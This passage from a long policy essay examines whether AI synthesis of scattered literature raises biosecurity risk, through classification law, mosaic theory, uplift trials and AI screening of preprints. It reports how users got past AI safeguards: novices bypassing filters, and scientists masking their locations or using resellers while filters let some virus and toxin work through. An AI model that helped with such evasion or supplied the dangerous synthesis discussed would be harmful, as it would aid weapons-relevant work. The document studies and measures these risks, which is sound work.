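The same defense is much weaker for a review article that brings A, B, C, D and E together, even if it truthfully claims to contain nothing new. With weak search, publishing the article raises the chance of getting all five pieces from 0.0024 to about 0.30, because the searcher now needs to find only the article. With strong search, it raises the chance from 0.59 to about 0.96, which is still a serious increase but a far smaller one in proportion. Machine synthesis therefore increases the importance of the scattered papers and makes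 a human-written review of them matter less in relative terms.

American law on government records tends to treat information as either public or not. The Freedom of Information Act (FOIA) lets people request federal records, with exemptions for secrets and other sensitive material. The Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press' *Waiver and Prior Disclosure* explains that exempt information generally loses its protection once somebody has disclosed it and it remains in a permanent public record. This test suits decisions about whether an agency may withhold a document, but it works less well for judging risk, because a fact in one forgotten thesis counts as public just as a fact in every textbook does. A biosecurity reviewer would learn more by asking how many sources contain the fact and how easily an outsider could find and understand them.

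### When the government classifies a collection

Officials who keep state secrets had to consider the risks of collections long before journal editors did. Section 1.7(e) of the Obama administration's *Executive Order 13526* (2009) lets an official classify a compilation of individually unclassified items if together they reveal "an additional association or relationship" that the items do not reveal separately. The relationship must meet the usual standards for classification, and the official must be able to identify or describe the damage that disclosure would do. If there is significant doubt, the information should stay unclassified.

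The Department of Defense's *Original Classification Authority and Writing a Security Classification Guide* (2025) turns this into instructions for officials. They must look for something new that appears only when the parts are combined. They should avoid classifying a compilation just because it puts a lot of information in one place, unless they can explain the damage. They must also record the decision in a guide, so that staff who handle the separate items know which combinations are classified.

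A collection can cause trouble by combining different facts, as in the five-paper model, or by accumulating similar ones. The US Atomic Energy Commission warned in 1959 that a single shipping record might show only a trivial quantity of material, while enough of them would reveal an important total. It is hard to say how many is enough. Quist (1991), in *Classification of Compilations of Information*, mentions a hypothetical case in which the location of one missile silo is unclassified and the locations of all 500 are secret. Nobody had a good answer to whether the locations of 23 silos, or of 499, should be secret.

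Quist, a classification officer at Oak Ridge, a nuclear site in Tennessee, thought that officials should not classify a compilation unless its compiler had added something of substance. His main reason was what nuclear officials called the keystone principle, which held that if a compilation is secret, at least one item in it must be secret too. If people can assemble a secret from five unclassified items, clearing all five was a mistake. The remedy is to classify one of them, because an adversary who can get all five can also assemble them.

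Quist also argued that an unclassified item by definition does no damage to national security, so any number of them together does none either, because zeros add up to zero. This would be a poor argument about the five papers, because their harm comes from the combination and is not a sum of separate harms. He could reply that one of the five was therefore never harmless. That is consistent, but it means an official can correctly judge which papers are harmless only after considering the whole set.

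Quist wrote that a classifier must assume that any recipient is highly qualified and thoroughly familiar with all the related information already released. In the model, this means setting the chance of finding each piece close to 1. Few readers came near that standard in 1991, and journal reviewers could reasonably assume a less capable reader. That assumption becomes harder to justify as software gets better at searching the whole literature for amateurs.

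Quist's exception for added substance is harder to apply now. It would justify secrecy for an expert's selection of the reliable measurements from a mass of published data, because the selection adds a judgment that the data do not contain, but not for a township map onto which a clerk has copied public records, however useful the map. He rejected a further exception for compilations that take great effort but no expertise. When an AI system selects and evaluates the material, the person who typed the request may have no expertise, yet the output may still contain expert judgment. Quist's distinction is then little help in deciding who should control the output.

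Courts have not always agreed with him. In *Taylor v. Department of the Army* (1982), a newspaper reporter requested the resource ratings of all 168 major Army combat units. An Army regulation stated that the ratings for a single unit were unclassified. A district judge ordered the Army to release all the ratings, observing that different people could request them one unit at a time. An appeals court reversed the order, relying largely on statements by three generals. Meanwhile, the Army had rewritten its regulation to classify single-unit ratings too, much as the keystone principle would suggest.

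In *American Friends Service Committee v. Department of Defense* (1987), an appeals court accepted that the Pentagon could classify bulletins listing technical reports. But it sent the case back for a lower court to find out, among other things, whether many of the entries also appeared in a catalog in public libraries, which is close to asking how redundant the bulletins were.

An editor could apply the test of looking for a new relationship, but would not have the legal power behind it. Under the executive order, officials can classify only information that the government owns, produces or controls, and they cannot classify basic research that is not clearly related to national security. The order would usually not cover five papers by university scientists on separate questions. The keystone remedy works only while at least one of the pieces remains unpublished.

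### Aggregation and inference in databases

Computer security specialists make a similar distinction about databases. They call it aggregation when a collection is more sensitive than any of its entries. For example, an agency might give one employee's telephone number to anyone who asks but refuse to release the whole directory, which would show how many people it employs and in which offices. They call it inference when someone works out a restricted fact from answers the database is allowed to give.

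For example, a company's database might hide individual salaries but give totals for groups. An employee asks for the total pay of a department of ten people, which is $700,000, and then for the total without its manager, which is $600,000. The database allows both queries, but subtracting one total from the other shows that the manager earns $100,000.

Refusing questions about small groups does not solve the problem, because both groups here were fairly large. A better system records what each user has already learned and checks whether the next answer would let them infer something they are not allowed to know. Some systems apply the same idea to whole files. For example, a consultant who has opened one bank's confidential records may no longer open those of a competing bank. Designers can also add small random errors to the totals, though this makes the totals somewhat less useful to honest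 users.

These methods test a sequence of disclosures, so they come closer to solving the five-paper problem than any rule about single documents. They work as long as the database controls every answer and can identify each user. Two users can defeat the record by sharing what they have learned, and no database has a record of what a user already knew. A refusal can also reveal information if the user can guess the reason for it. Designers also have to specify in advance which inferences are forbidden, which is much easier for salaries than for biology.

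Published papers have no such gatekeeper. A publisher may know who downloaded an article from its own site, but not what that person has read elsewhere. A company that runs an AI service may see a longer sequence of questions, but only those sent to its own system.

### The magazine article about the hydrogen bomb

In 1979 the American government tried to stop the magazine *The Progressive* from publishing an article on how a hydrogen bomb works, which the freelance writer Howard Morland said he had pieced together from public sources. One of the magazine's editors had sent the article to the Department of Energy to check its accuracy. The department replied that much of it was secret and offered to help rewrite those parts. The magazine refused, and the government went to court.

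In *United States v. Progressive, Inc.* (Warren, 1979), the government argued that it could censor even public-domain information if that information, when "drawn together, synthesized and collated", threatened immediate, direct and irreparable harm. The defendants replied that any diligent person could find the same material. Warren, the district judge, sided with the government and temporarily barred the magazine from publishing the disputed passages. To his knowledge, no American court had restrained a publication in this way before.

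Judge Warren gave two separate reasons. He found that the article contained vital concepts that were not in the public realm. He also held that even where the information was public, the court had to recognize the skill Morland had needed to pick out what was relevant, ask the right questions and guess well. The article was probably not a do-it-yourself guide, since building such a bomb takes a large industry, but it could help a medium-sized country avoid unproductive approaches and build one sooner. Warren thought the time saved could matter a great deal. In the end he relied on what he called the "disparity of risk": unlike a nuclear war, a wrong decision against the magazine could be reversed by a later court.

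Warren applied a marginal test, but he counted selection, accuracy and saved time, as well as new facts, among the things a paper can add. A biosecurity reviewer could usefully do the same, especially with review articles.

The facts were hard to establish. The physicist Hans Bethe, in a statement for the government, said that the public literature did not reveal the design described in the article. *The United States vs. The Progressive* quotes an expert statement for the other side, which said that an independent panel might well conclude that many competent scientists could work out the design from public documents and ordinary reasoning. Warren considered appointing his own experts but decided that they would only add more opinions. He remarked that wise and patriotic people had reached opposite conclusions.

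The injunction did not keep the information secret. A newspaper in Madison, Wisconsin, printed a letter about the bomb that September, and the Justice Department dropped the case the next day. *The Progressive* published Morland's article in November (First Amendment Encyclopedia, *United States v. Progressive, Inc*). Suppressing one synthesis had left its sources available for others to use. But some officials doubted that the article was based only on public sources. *H-Bomb Scientists Suspected of Leaks* (Babcock and O'Toole, 1979) reported that the Energy Department suspected sympathetic scientists at government laboratories of helping the writers, who denied it.

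The Federation of American Scientists told the court that similar disputes might arise over other technologies, such as recombinant DNA, the basis of genetic engineering. It wanted the parties to settle such disputes outside the courtroom. Warren offered them a panel of two weapons scientists, two people from the media and a lawyer or retired judge. Any biosecurity body that judged collections of papers would probably need a similar mix of members.

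### The mosaic theory and the problem of proof

In disputes over government records, lawyers call this kind of reasoning the mosaic theory. In an early version, *Halkin v. Helms* (1978), an appeals court compared intelligence work to "the construction of a mosaic" from thousands of innocuous-looking pieces. Agencies use the theory under FOIA to argue that they must withhold a record that is harmless on its own because an adversary could combine it with others. The judge decides whether that is plausible and usually defers to the agency's security experts.

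Jaffer (2010), in *The Mosaic Theory*, calls the theory uncontroversial as a statement of fact and says the disputes begin when people use it as an argument. Intelligence agencies also believe in it for their own purposes. In 2005, American intelligence officials opened a center to collect freely available information, from foreign news reports to slogans on T-shirts.

That year David Pozen, then a law student at Yale, published what its abstract describes as the first detailed study of the theory. In the abstract, reprinted in Free Government Information's *New paper on “The Mosaic Theory”*, Pozen accepts the theory as "essentially valid." He objected that agencies had relied on it more aggressively since the September 11 attacks, in ways that were unfalsifiable and open to abuse. He wanted judges to examine such claims more closely than they had.

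Pozen explained in an interview for WNYC Studios' *Sum of Its Parts* that when an agency says some unknown adversary might use a record in some unknown way, the person who requested it cannot show that no such adversary or use exists. Almost any fact becomes more useful when combined with the right other facts, so the argument has no clear limit. Agencies are also drawn to it when their other reasons are weak. Pozen's worst example was *North Jersey Media v. Ashcroft*, in which the government closed a whole category of deportation hearings to the public after September 11 without considering what each hearing might reveal. Paraphrasing the government's argument, the court said it could not see the mosaic. Pozen could not understand why a court would be less able to see one than anyone else.

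Pozen counted only one FOIA case in which the theory had failed. In *Gerstein v. Department of Justice*, a reporter wanted summary statistics on search warrants that let the FBI delay telling the target. The government argued that adversaries could study the pattern and adapt. The court considered for itself how adversaries could do this, found the argument too weak and ordered the release. Pozen thought other judges should do the same, asking an agency for a realistic account of the threat while still respecting its expertise.

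Judges may not do this often. *Defense and Deference* (Perlin, 2020) studied FOIA decisions on classified information, a larger class than mosaic claims, and found that courts upheld the government's position despite substandard submissions 76.2% of the time. The quality of the submission made no statistically significant difference to who won. If judges accept vague claims as readily as careful ones, agencies have little reason to prepare careful ones. A journal committee that deferred in the same way to anyone who suspected a mosaic could refuse harmless papers and never learn of its mistake.

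Courts find it easier to judge a collection that somebody has already made. Kerr, in *The Mosaic Theory of the Fourth Amendment*, describes how five Supreme Court justices, in a case about tracking a car by GPS, considered a long series of police observations as a whole. Earlier courts had judged each step of an investigation separately. The police had already gathered the observations in that case, whereas a biosecurity reviewer usually has to imagine who might combine papers and what the combination would be.

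Perlin proposes making agencies state a probability that disclosure will cause harm. That would help with papers too, because a reviewer would have to name the missing pieces, say where they are and estimate how likely a reader is to find them. The estimate would still be rough, because few experts could tell a 0.9 chance of finding each piece from a 0.8 chance, and in the five-piece model that difference cuts the chance of success from 0.59 to 0.33. But other people could at least question a stated estimate and compare it with test results.

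The most direct way to check a claim that individually harmless documents are hazardous together is to give capable people only the public material and see what they can make of it. The FBI once ran a test of this kind. In *Shapiro v. Department of Justice* (D.C. Circuit, 2019), Judge Williams recalls that the bureau's director described an exercise called "Operation Mosaic" in 1982, which concerned what people could piece together from records released under FOIA. If a test like this produced a dangerous biological result, the testers would have created the synthesis they were worried about, and they would have to keep it secret.

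## How much does AI add to what a reader could already assemble from the literature?

Since 2023, researchers have been running cautious versions of the FBI's exercise that add AI. Most use exam questions or harmless laboratory work instead of dangerous work. In the better studies, some participants get AI models while others get only the internet, and the researchers measure the difference in performance, which they call uplift.

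To turn a literature into a result, a person has to find the relevant papers, combine them, supply what they leave out, and carry out the work in a laboratory. The five-piece model covered only the first of these four steps. AI might help a great deal with one step and hardly at all with another, and a person who fails at any of them won't get the result. Researchers have tested how well AI searches and answers questions far more often than they have tested what people can do with the answers in a laboratory.

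### Finding papers and combining them

FutureHouse, a nonprofit laboratory, built PaperQA2, a system that searches papers and writes answers with citations. In *Language Agents Achieve Superhuman Synthesis of Scientific Knowledge* (2024), Skarlinski and colleagues tested it on biology questions whose answers appear in the body of one paper but not in its abstract. Of the questions they attempted, PaperQA2 got about 85% right and human biologists about 74%. The biologists skipped fewer questions, so both answered about two-thirds of the whole set correctly.

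Those questions test how well a system finds information. The same year, Asai and colleagues tested how well their system, OpenScholar, combines information from 45 million open-access papers to answer research questions. Scientists compared its answers with those written by other experts. They preferred OpenScholar's answers 51% of the time when it used a small model and 70% of the time when it used GPT-4o, partly because its answers covered more material. Without the paper search, they preferred GPT-4o's answers only 32% of the time, so most of the advantage came from retrieving papers rather than from what the model had learned in training.

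Both systems are old for this field. More recently, Stanford researchers built an AI research assistant, Biomni, partly because papers and data were accumulating faster than scientists could use them. Moran writes in *AI co-scientist performs biomedical research ‘at expert level’ in less time* that Biomni works at the level of an expert but faster.

AI seems able to find a published fact about as well as a specialist, and to combine papers on an ordinary scientific question well enough to satisfy specialists. But in both tests somebody had already written the question, and a person who asks how one finding bears on another already suspects that they are related. Neither test measured the harder task of noticing that five papers from different fields belong together.

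### Facts that no training document states

A model can also combine documents without searching for them, because it was trained on a large part of the literature. Treutlein and colleagues showed this in *Connecting the Dots* (2024) by further training a model on documents that each gave the distance between a known city and a city identified only by a code number. Afterwards the model could say that the unnamed city was Paris and answer questions about it, without seeing the documents again or writing out any reasoning. In other experiments, models inferred from records of single tosses that a coin was biased, and described a mathematical function after training only on separate input-output pairs. The ability was unreliable, especially in smaller models and with more complicated patterns.

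Balesni, Korbak and Evans found a limit later that year in *The Two-Hop Curse*. They trained models on pairs of invented facts that formed a chain, with each fact in its own document. The models did no better than chance at linking the two facts when they had to answer immediately, but they often succeeded when they could write out their reasoning. That limit matters less now, because current models routinely reason at length before they answer.

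These facts were all simple and harmless, and the experimenters had designed the training documents so that the pieces fitted together. In the five-paper case, a model would have to do the same with messy, partly contradictory papers scattered among millions of others. The experiments show that a model can in principle infer something that no author wrote down, which complicates any plan to leave dangerous data out of training.

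### Novices at a computer

The largest measured gains from AI come from people who worked only on a computer. For *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, a study by the company Scale AI and the nonprofit SecureBio, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) recruited 57 people with little or no experience of complex biology experiments. Ten of them, with backgrounds such as English or philosophy, answered written and multiple-choice questions over two months, alternating between working with and without AI. The other 47 had scientific or technical training and could program. Most of them did one long task each, either with or without AI.

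People in the AI condition could use several of the best models of mid-2025, compare their answers, and request research reports from a tool that searches the web. People in the comparison condition could use the internet but no AI, including the AI summaries that appear above search results. Participants had up to 13 hours for the longest tasks.

With AI, the novices' accuracy rose from about 5% to just over 17%, which is about three and a half times as high. Zhang and colleagues describe the novices as 4.16 times more accurate with AI, and others have repeated the figure, but it is an odds ratio. The table gives average scores, out of 1, on four of the tasks.

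| Task | Novices, internet only | Novices with AI | Experts without AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting questions | 0.05 | 0.28 | 0.22 |
| Questions on human pathogens | 0.10 | 0.41 | 0.31 |
| A biological coding task | 0.17 | 0.78 | – |
| A long virology design problem, with the key paper supplied | 0.58 | 0.53 | – |

Novices using AI outscored experts on three of the four question sets that both groups answered. The experts had 15 to 30 minutes per question, so the comparison favors any novice who took longer. On many tasks, the models did better alone than novices did using them. In molecular biology, for example, the best model scored 0.49 alone, while novices using AI scored 0.25. Many novices evidently asked the wrong questions or rejected good answers.

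The main weakness is the small number of participants. Six of the eight question sets depend on the same ten people, some of whom may have had practice in testing AI models. A few participants also found questions from two public sets online. Even so, a gain this large and consistent is unlikely to be due to chance. It also came despite the safeguards on commercial models, and about 90% of the participants who used AI gave no sign of trouble getting around them.

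These tasks test the first three steps together. To answer a troubleshooting question, a novice may need to find a paper, relate it to another and guess at something neither mentions, and the score doesn't show which of these the AI did.

### What the papers leave out

Scientists write papers for other scientists, so they omit what any trained reader knows. They also tend to report the version of an experiment that worked and leave out the failures that led to it. Much of this missing knowledge is in manuals, theses and forum posts, and AI models have absorbed a good deal of it. According to METR (2026), a nonprofit that tests AI models, OpenAI's model o3 outperformed 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties in early 2025.

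The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) has tested whether models can write instructions that a laboratory could follow. According to AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, models first produced experimental protocols that experts judged accurate in late 2024, and laboratory work has since shown that such protocols are feasible. On open-ended questions in chemistry and biology, the best models now exceed the institute's expert baseline by up to 60%. Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK's AISI finds*, a news account of the same research, reports that non-experts with AI were almost five times as likely to write a feasible protocol for recreating a virus as non-experts with the internet alone. Writing a protocol requires combining scattered instructions and filling their gaps, so this result bears more directly on the third step than any exam does.

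Models are weaker at deciding what to do when an experiment gives an unexpected result. The company Gamow Labs took 20 real decisions from the records of drug-discovery and genomics laboratories and withheld what the scientists had done next. Reilly, Damon and McKinnon (2026) report in *LabBench* that the two best agents, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, met about 41% of the criteria for the right next step. The agents interpreted the earlier experiments well but seldom chose the right next experiment. Given a one-sentence hint, they often produced the missing knowledge, so they seem to have known more than they applied. The criteria reflect what one laboratory decided, so a different but sensible choice would score badly.

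In November 2026, OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* introduced 100 routine laboratory tasks that require models to interpret raw data. It warned that older tests, which use charts and images that authors had selected for their papers, may miss the ambiguity of everyday work. A model that reads a paper's figures correctly may still misread a blurred image from a failed experiment, and someone trying to reproduce work from the literature will see many such images.

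### Novices in a laboratory

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested the fourth step directly. The nonprofit Active Site gave 153 people, most of them undergraduates, access to a real laboratory for eight weeks in the summer of 2025. It randomly assigned 77 of them to use AI models and the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. The AI companies had switched off the models' safety filters for the trial.

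Participants worked alone on five tasks that together imitate making a virus from its genetic sequence. Staff told them the goal of each task but gave no instructions, so they had to find a method and pick the right materials from a list that included useless ones. They therefore had to go through all four steps, although the organizers supplied the building, equipment and materials and kept the tasks separate.

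Four people in the AI group (5.2%) and five in the internet group, which had no AI (6.6%), completed the three core tasks. The AI group did better on most of the separate tasks, but only the difference in growing cells, where 69% succeeded compared with 55% of the internet group, came close to statistical significance. Among people who attended nearly every session, the figures for growing cells were 80% and 63%, and that difference was significant. The AI group also got further through the procedures and had a higher completion rate on 21 of the 22 steps that staff tracked.

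When Hong and colleagues pooled the tasks, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. The plausible range ran from 0.74, which would mean that AI made success less likely, to 2.6. The trial was too small to settle whether AI helped, because so few people in either group finished. The organizers had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. At the rates they saw, they had only about a one-in-three chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The trial is good evidence that the models of mid-2025 did not have a very large effect, but it can't rule out a smaller one.

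Expert forecasts of the outcome were inaccurate. For *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 30 people with strong forecasting records, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists for predictions. According to Hong and colleagues, the forecasts were 12% for the internet group and 27% for the AI group, which were both too high and also misjudged the gap between the groups. *How AI makes biological research more dangerous* (Bettelheim and Owens, 2026) mentions a poll in which 70% of more than 100 national security experts thought that AI meaningfully raises the risk of a bioweapon or will within two or three years. The inaccurate forecasts are a reason to treat that poll with caution.

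### Why did AI help so little at the bench?

The obvious explanation is tacit knowledge, the skill people gain through practice and cannot easily put into words. Both groups in the Active Site trial named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single AI model, presumably because a video shows how to hold the equipment and what healthy cells look like. Participants who used AI lost confidence in it between the second and eighth weeks, while those without it became more confident that it would have helped them.

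Rodriguez, Mak and Admans later analysed the participants' conversations with the models and found that the models often gave wrong advice, which was a second cause (*Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, SecureBio, November 2026). In the cloning task, where participants had to join pieces of DNA, models recommended the wrong pieces and the wrong method. A skilled biologist might have noticed, but a novice could not. When the analysts gave the problem to models from 2026, those models recommended the right pieces and method. So some of what looked like a lack of manual skill was a lack of correct information, which newer models have at least partly supplied.

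Nobody has published a repeat of the Active Site trial with the models of late 2026, so the size of the improvement is unknown. AISI's internal studies suggest that models have become more helpful. Transformer reports that the institute found novices could succeed at hard laboratory tasks with an AI model's help, and that models were significantly more helpful than PhD-level experts at troubleshooting. The published summary omits how many novices took part and how many would have succeeded without the model, the details that made the Active Site trial informative.

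Hall, in *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments*, describes a 2026 study by Google, Google DeepMind and MIT that found a similar gap among trained scientists, who use AI heavily but get less help from it in the laboratory. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity*, a review published in September 2026, concludes from the two novice studies that uplift may be much greater for digital analysis than for physical work.

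### The sceptical case

A sceptic can use this gap to argue against worrying about the corpus. Papers do not contain the skill needed to repeat the work they describe, so a perfect synthesis of every paper would not contain it either. On this view, AI helps novices most, but they lack the skill to use the synthesis. Experts have the skill, but they can already read the papers.

Peppin, Reuel and colleagues (2024) set out the empirical case most fully in *The Reality of AI and Biorisk*. They pointed out that getting information is an early step in a long process that also requires materials, a laboratory, specialist training and a way of releasing the product. They cited estimates that only about 30,000 people worldwide have the necessary skills and access. They also showed that the evidence was then weak. The study that had caused the most alarm gave chatbots to three small groups of students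 and had no comparison group with only the internet. A RAND study with 45 participants and an OpenAI study with 100 made that comparison and found no statistically significant gain. Anthropic made it too and reported a minor gain, but without full details. One contractor, Gryphon Scientific, had taken part in all three of these comparison studies.

Later work has resolved some of this. The claim that AI adds nothing beyond what the internet offers no longer holds for work at a computer, where Zhang and colleagues found a large gain and AISI found another. The newer studies also have better designs. Hong and colleagues registered their main outcome before the trial started, and the people judging the samples did not know which group had produced them.

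The warning that test scores may not carry over to laboratories has been well supported so far. Models that beat virologists in exams barely helped novices make a virus, and the forecasters who expected otherwise were wrong. But the warning describes the gap between test scores and laboratory results at one point in time, and SecureBio and RAND's analysis of conversations suggests that better advice could narrow it.

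The objection about hands-on skill still holds in part. Growing cells was supposed to be hard to learn without a teacher, but more than half of the internet group managed it, so some tacit skills are easier to pick up than experts assume. About 94% of all participants still failed to complete the core sequence. No trial has covered the other links in Peppin and colleagues' chain, because the organizers of the Active Site trial provided the laboratory and the materials.

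The weakest part of the argument is its claim about experts. A virologist can read virology papers but may be a novice in the other fields where the five pieces lie. GovAI's *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape* describes AI agents that now run some biological design software, which lets expert users test far more designs than before. This might matter more than anything AI does for beginners. There appears to be no published trial of what AI adds for trained biologists working at the bench, so we know least about its effect on the people best able to use a synthesis.

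### What Anthropic saw its users do

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) describes five cases in which trained scientists used Claude, the company's AI model, for biology that could support weapons development. The company said it knew of no earlier public disclosure of this kind by a private firm. Two cases involved experiments to alter viruses in ways that could make them more dangerous, one a grant application on how certain viruses evade the immune system, and two the computer-aided study or redesign of toxins. Anthropic did not name the institutions or countries, and did not claim that anyone intended harm.

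The users were working scientists, all in places where Anthropic doesn't offer its service, and they had disguised their locations or gone through resellers. One of them exchanged thousands of messages with Claude over several weeks, using its knowledge of the scientific literature to plan experiments and interpret results. Anthropic judged that this gave the researcher limited uplift, mostly clerical help with analysis and study design. Filters had blocked the work on the company's stronger models, which left the researcher with the weakest ones. In another case, a more capable model drafted an entire grant application, from hypothesis to statistical plan, in about an hour. The filters allowed it because the proposal was about weakening a virus. They also allowed most of the toxin work, since Anthropic had designed them to keep novices away from known mass-casualty weapons.

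These cases don't measure uplift, because nobody knows what the same scientists would have achieved without Claude. Anthropic also chose them because they were notable. In 30 days of activity linked to what it calls adversarial state institutions, it found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science. Gregory Koblentz, a biodefense scholar at George Mason University, says in *Anthropic report* (Gounder, 2026) that nobody could tell from the cases whether the research was connected to a weapons program. He said scientists might evade the restrictions to keep their work secret, or simply because they wanted the best tools.

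Anthropic took the cases as evidence that state-linked researchers want to use its models for dual-use work, but not as evidence that Claude had brought a biological attack closer. Tests had clearly shown that its 2025 models could not meaningfully help a sophisticated user with dangerous research, but the company says it can no longer give the same assurance about its current models.

### How much of the uplift comes from synthesis?

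No published uplift study isolates the effect of using AI to combine findings from the literature. The trials compare people who have AI with people who don't, and those who have it can also use it to search, learn, troubleshoot and check arithmetic. The gain from 5% to 17% could therefore reflect any of these uses, not only combining the literature.

In the study by Zhang and colleagues, nearly all of the novices with AI said they used it for research, and about 80% said it gave them direct answers to key questions. Asked what had helped most, 35% chose explanations of concepts and 25% chose finding information. From the written answers, the researchers estimated that AI raised the correction of major errors by about 37 percentage points (plausible range 6 to 67). Lists of sources rose by 16 points. They suspect that corrected errors explain more of the gain than explanations or information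 gathering do. In the laboratory, AI helped most with growing cells, for which the models could give step-by-step instructions, and failed at cloning, where participants needed the right choice for a particular design. AI seems to have helped more by teaching a standard technique than by assembling one from scattered sources.

The closest thing to a separate measurement comes from one task, the long virology problem, for which Zhang and colleagues gave every novice the key published paper. Of the eight sets, it was the only one on which AI brought no gain, and the group without AI scored slightly higher. They suggest that providing the paper turned a search problem into a reading problem. If so, much of AI's advantage on the other sets may come from finding the right source. But the result supports that explanation only weakly, because the organizers never set the same problem without the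 paper, they accidentally left out part of the instructions, and some models refused to help.

Tutoring and synthesis also overlap. A model that corrects a novice's mistake without searching the literature may be drawing on a dozen papers in its training data, and neither the novice nor the researcher can tell which papers. Some of what the studies count as tutoring is probably synthesis that happened during training.

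On present evidence, tutoring and error correction probably account for more of the measured uplift than combining scattered papers does, though nobody can yet quantify either share. A trial with harmless material could. Researchers would choose a task that requires information from several papers and give half of the novices a folder of exactly those papers. Half of the novices with the folder, and half of those without it, would also get AI. If AI helped the people without the folder much more than the people with it, the difference would measure what AI adds by finding the papers. A second folder, with an expert's summary that connects the papers, would show how much AI adds by combining them.

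## Can the literature be screened as a whole?

A program can read more abstracts in a day than a journal committee reads in a year, and a few research teams have used programs to screen a large part of the literature at once. In *The Biosecurity Blind Spot*, Sharma, Singh and colleagues (2026) screened 52,713 bioRxiv preprints from 2024 and 2025. They first searched the titles and abstracts for the names of dangerous agents, technical procedures and policy terms. They took these search terms from American policy and from the control list of the Australia Group, an association of governments that coordinates export controls. The search kept 2,361 preprints (4.5%), and an AI model, GPT-4.1, scored the 1,000 most recent of these.

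The model gave each abstract a score from 0 to 5 on 17 criteria. Nine covered DURC, and three covered "pathogens with enhanced pandemic potential" (PEPP), a category from the 2024 American policy. Sharma and colleagues devised the other five, which they called governance criteria, to cover practical detail such as exact quantities or production methods. The model scored every abstract three times, with the criteria in a different order each time, and a paper was flagged if its average score on any criterion reached 3. A score of 3 meant clear indirect evidence of a concern, or partial direct evidence.

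The model flagged 232 of the 1,000 papers. Of these, 56 scored 3 or more on both DURC and PEPP, and 13 did so on all three groups of criteria.

| Criteria | Papers flagged, out of 1,000 | Agreement between runs |
|---|---|---|
| DURC (nine criteria) | 114 | 0.53 to 0.80 |
| PEPP (three criteria) | 142 | 0.55 to 0.78 |
| Governance (five criteria) | 53 | 0.33 to 0.73 |
| Any of the 17 | 232 | 0.33 to 0.80 |

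If the 1,361 papers the model did not score are like the 1,000 it did, the full set would produce about 550 flags. That is 1% of the preprints collected, or roughly five papers a week.

### How much do the flags mean?

To check that GPT-4.1 was not scoring at random, Sharma and colleagues also tested it on 500 bioRxiv papers that the word filter had rejected and 500 arXiv papers, most of them outside biology. These averaged 0.020 and 0.001 out of 5, compared with 1.162 for the papers the filter had kept. The model can evidently tell papers about dangerous pathogens from papers on other subjects, but that is an easy test. The study did not include a harder test that mixed hazardous virology papers with harmless ones.

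A second model, gpt-oss-120b, gave the same filtered papers an average score of only 0.19. Either the two models score papers very differently or the averages were calculated in different ways. GPT-4.1's average of 1.162 is hard to reconcile with the study's charts, in which most of its scores are zero and few reach 1.

The last column of the table gives Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 when the runs agree perfectly and 0 when they agree no more than expected by chance. Krippendorff recommends at least 0.80 for firm conclusions and 0.67 for tentative ones. GPT-4.1 did not reach 0.80 on any criterion and fell below 0.67 on about half. Agreement was worst on routes for making or acquiring an agent and on details of weaponization, which a security reviewer would probably most want to know. GPT-4.1 dates from 2025, and a newer model might well be more consistent. But alpha measures only whether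 a model gives the same verdict each time, not whether the verdict is correct.

The study also labels its DURC criteria inconsistently. In the definitions and charts, the fourth criterion is a change in the hosts that a pathogen can infect, but in the reliability table it is enhanced transmissibility. The fourth to ninth labels all differ in this way, so a reader can't tell whether the agreement reported for a criterion belongs to the criterion that produced the flags.

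Sharma and colleagues did not have human experts check the results on a large scale, and they read no full texts, although the methods section would hold most of the usable detail. One of the PEPP criteria is only that a paper involves a pathogen that could spread widely among people, so a study of a vaccine against such a virus could be flagged for its subject alone. The study shows that writing close to dual-use subjects is common on bioRxiv and that a cheap program can find a good deal of it. How much of it is hazardous remains unknown, and Sharma and colleagues do not argue that the flagged preprints are dangerous.

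### What word lists miss

The filter may also have rejected papers that deserved a flag. The study does not report whether the model flagged any of the 500 papers in the control sample. Even if it flagged none, about 300 of the 50,352 rejected papers could still have deserved a flag.

Godbold, Sharkey and colleagues (2026), in *Discerning dangerous gain of function*, show how badly a search term can perform. They collected 20,099 papers from PubMed, the main index of biomedical research, that used the phrase "gain of function" in the title or abstract. Nearly three-quarters concerned human genes and mentioned no microbe. Software and human readers reduced the rest to 145 papers that seemed to concern dangerous gain-of-function research, and 59 of those were reviews, commentaries or policy papers. Of the 86 that reported experiments, 47 concerned drug resistance. Fifteen papers described experiments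 that fitted the definition of dangerous gain of function.

A search for the phrase also missed most of the papers it should have found. Godbold and colleagues knew of 62 papers in which scientists had moved a harmful gene into a different microbe and shown that it still worked, but only 12 of them used the phrase. None of the bacteria or viruses in the 15 experiments was a select agent, so a filter built largely from the names of listed agents, like the one used on bioRxiv, could easily miss work of this kind.

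The number of papers a keyword filter catches depends largely on the length of its word list. In *A Biosecurity Agent for Lifecycle LLM Biosecurity Alignment*, Meng and Zhang (2025) tried three lists on an archive of coronavirus papers. The shortest removed 0.46% of the archive and the longest removed 70.40%.

A trained classifier can do better than a word list. In *Understanding the Global Gain-of-Function Research Landscape* (2023), Schuerger, Batalis and colleagues at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology trained software to search 159,227 candidate papers for experiments that strengthen or weaken a pathogen, and had experts check samples of its output. The software found about 80% of the relevant papers, and about 58% of the papers it picked were relevant. These figures are respectable for a fairly common type of experiment. Truly hazardous papers are presumably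 much rarer, so if a classifier had the same error rates when searching for them, a larger share of the papers it flagged would be false alarms.

### False alarms

The bioRxiv collection averages 26,356 preprints a year. Suppose 10 of them are hazardous, and a program catches 90% of hazardous papers and correctly clears 99% of harmless ones. Nobody has measured these rates for any real program, and they are generous. The program would find 9 of the 10 and wrongly flag about 263 others, so about one flag in thirty would be right.

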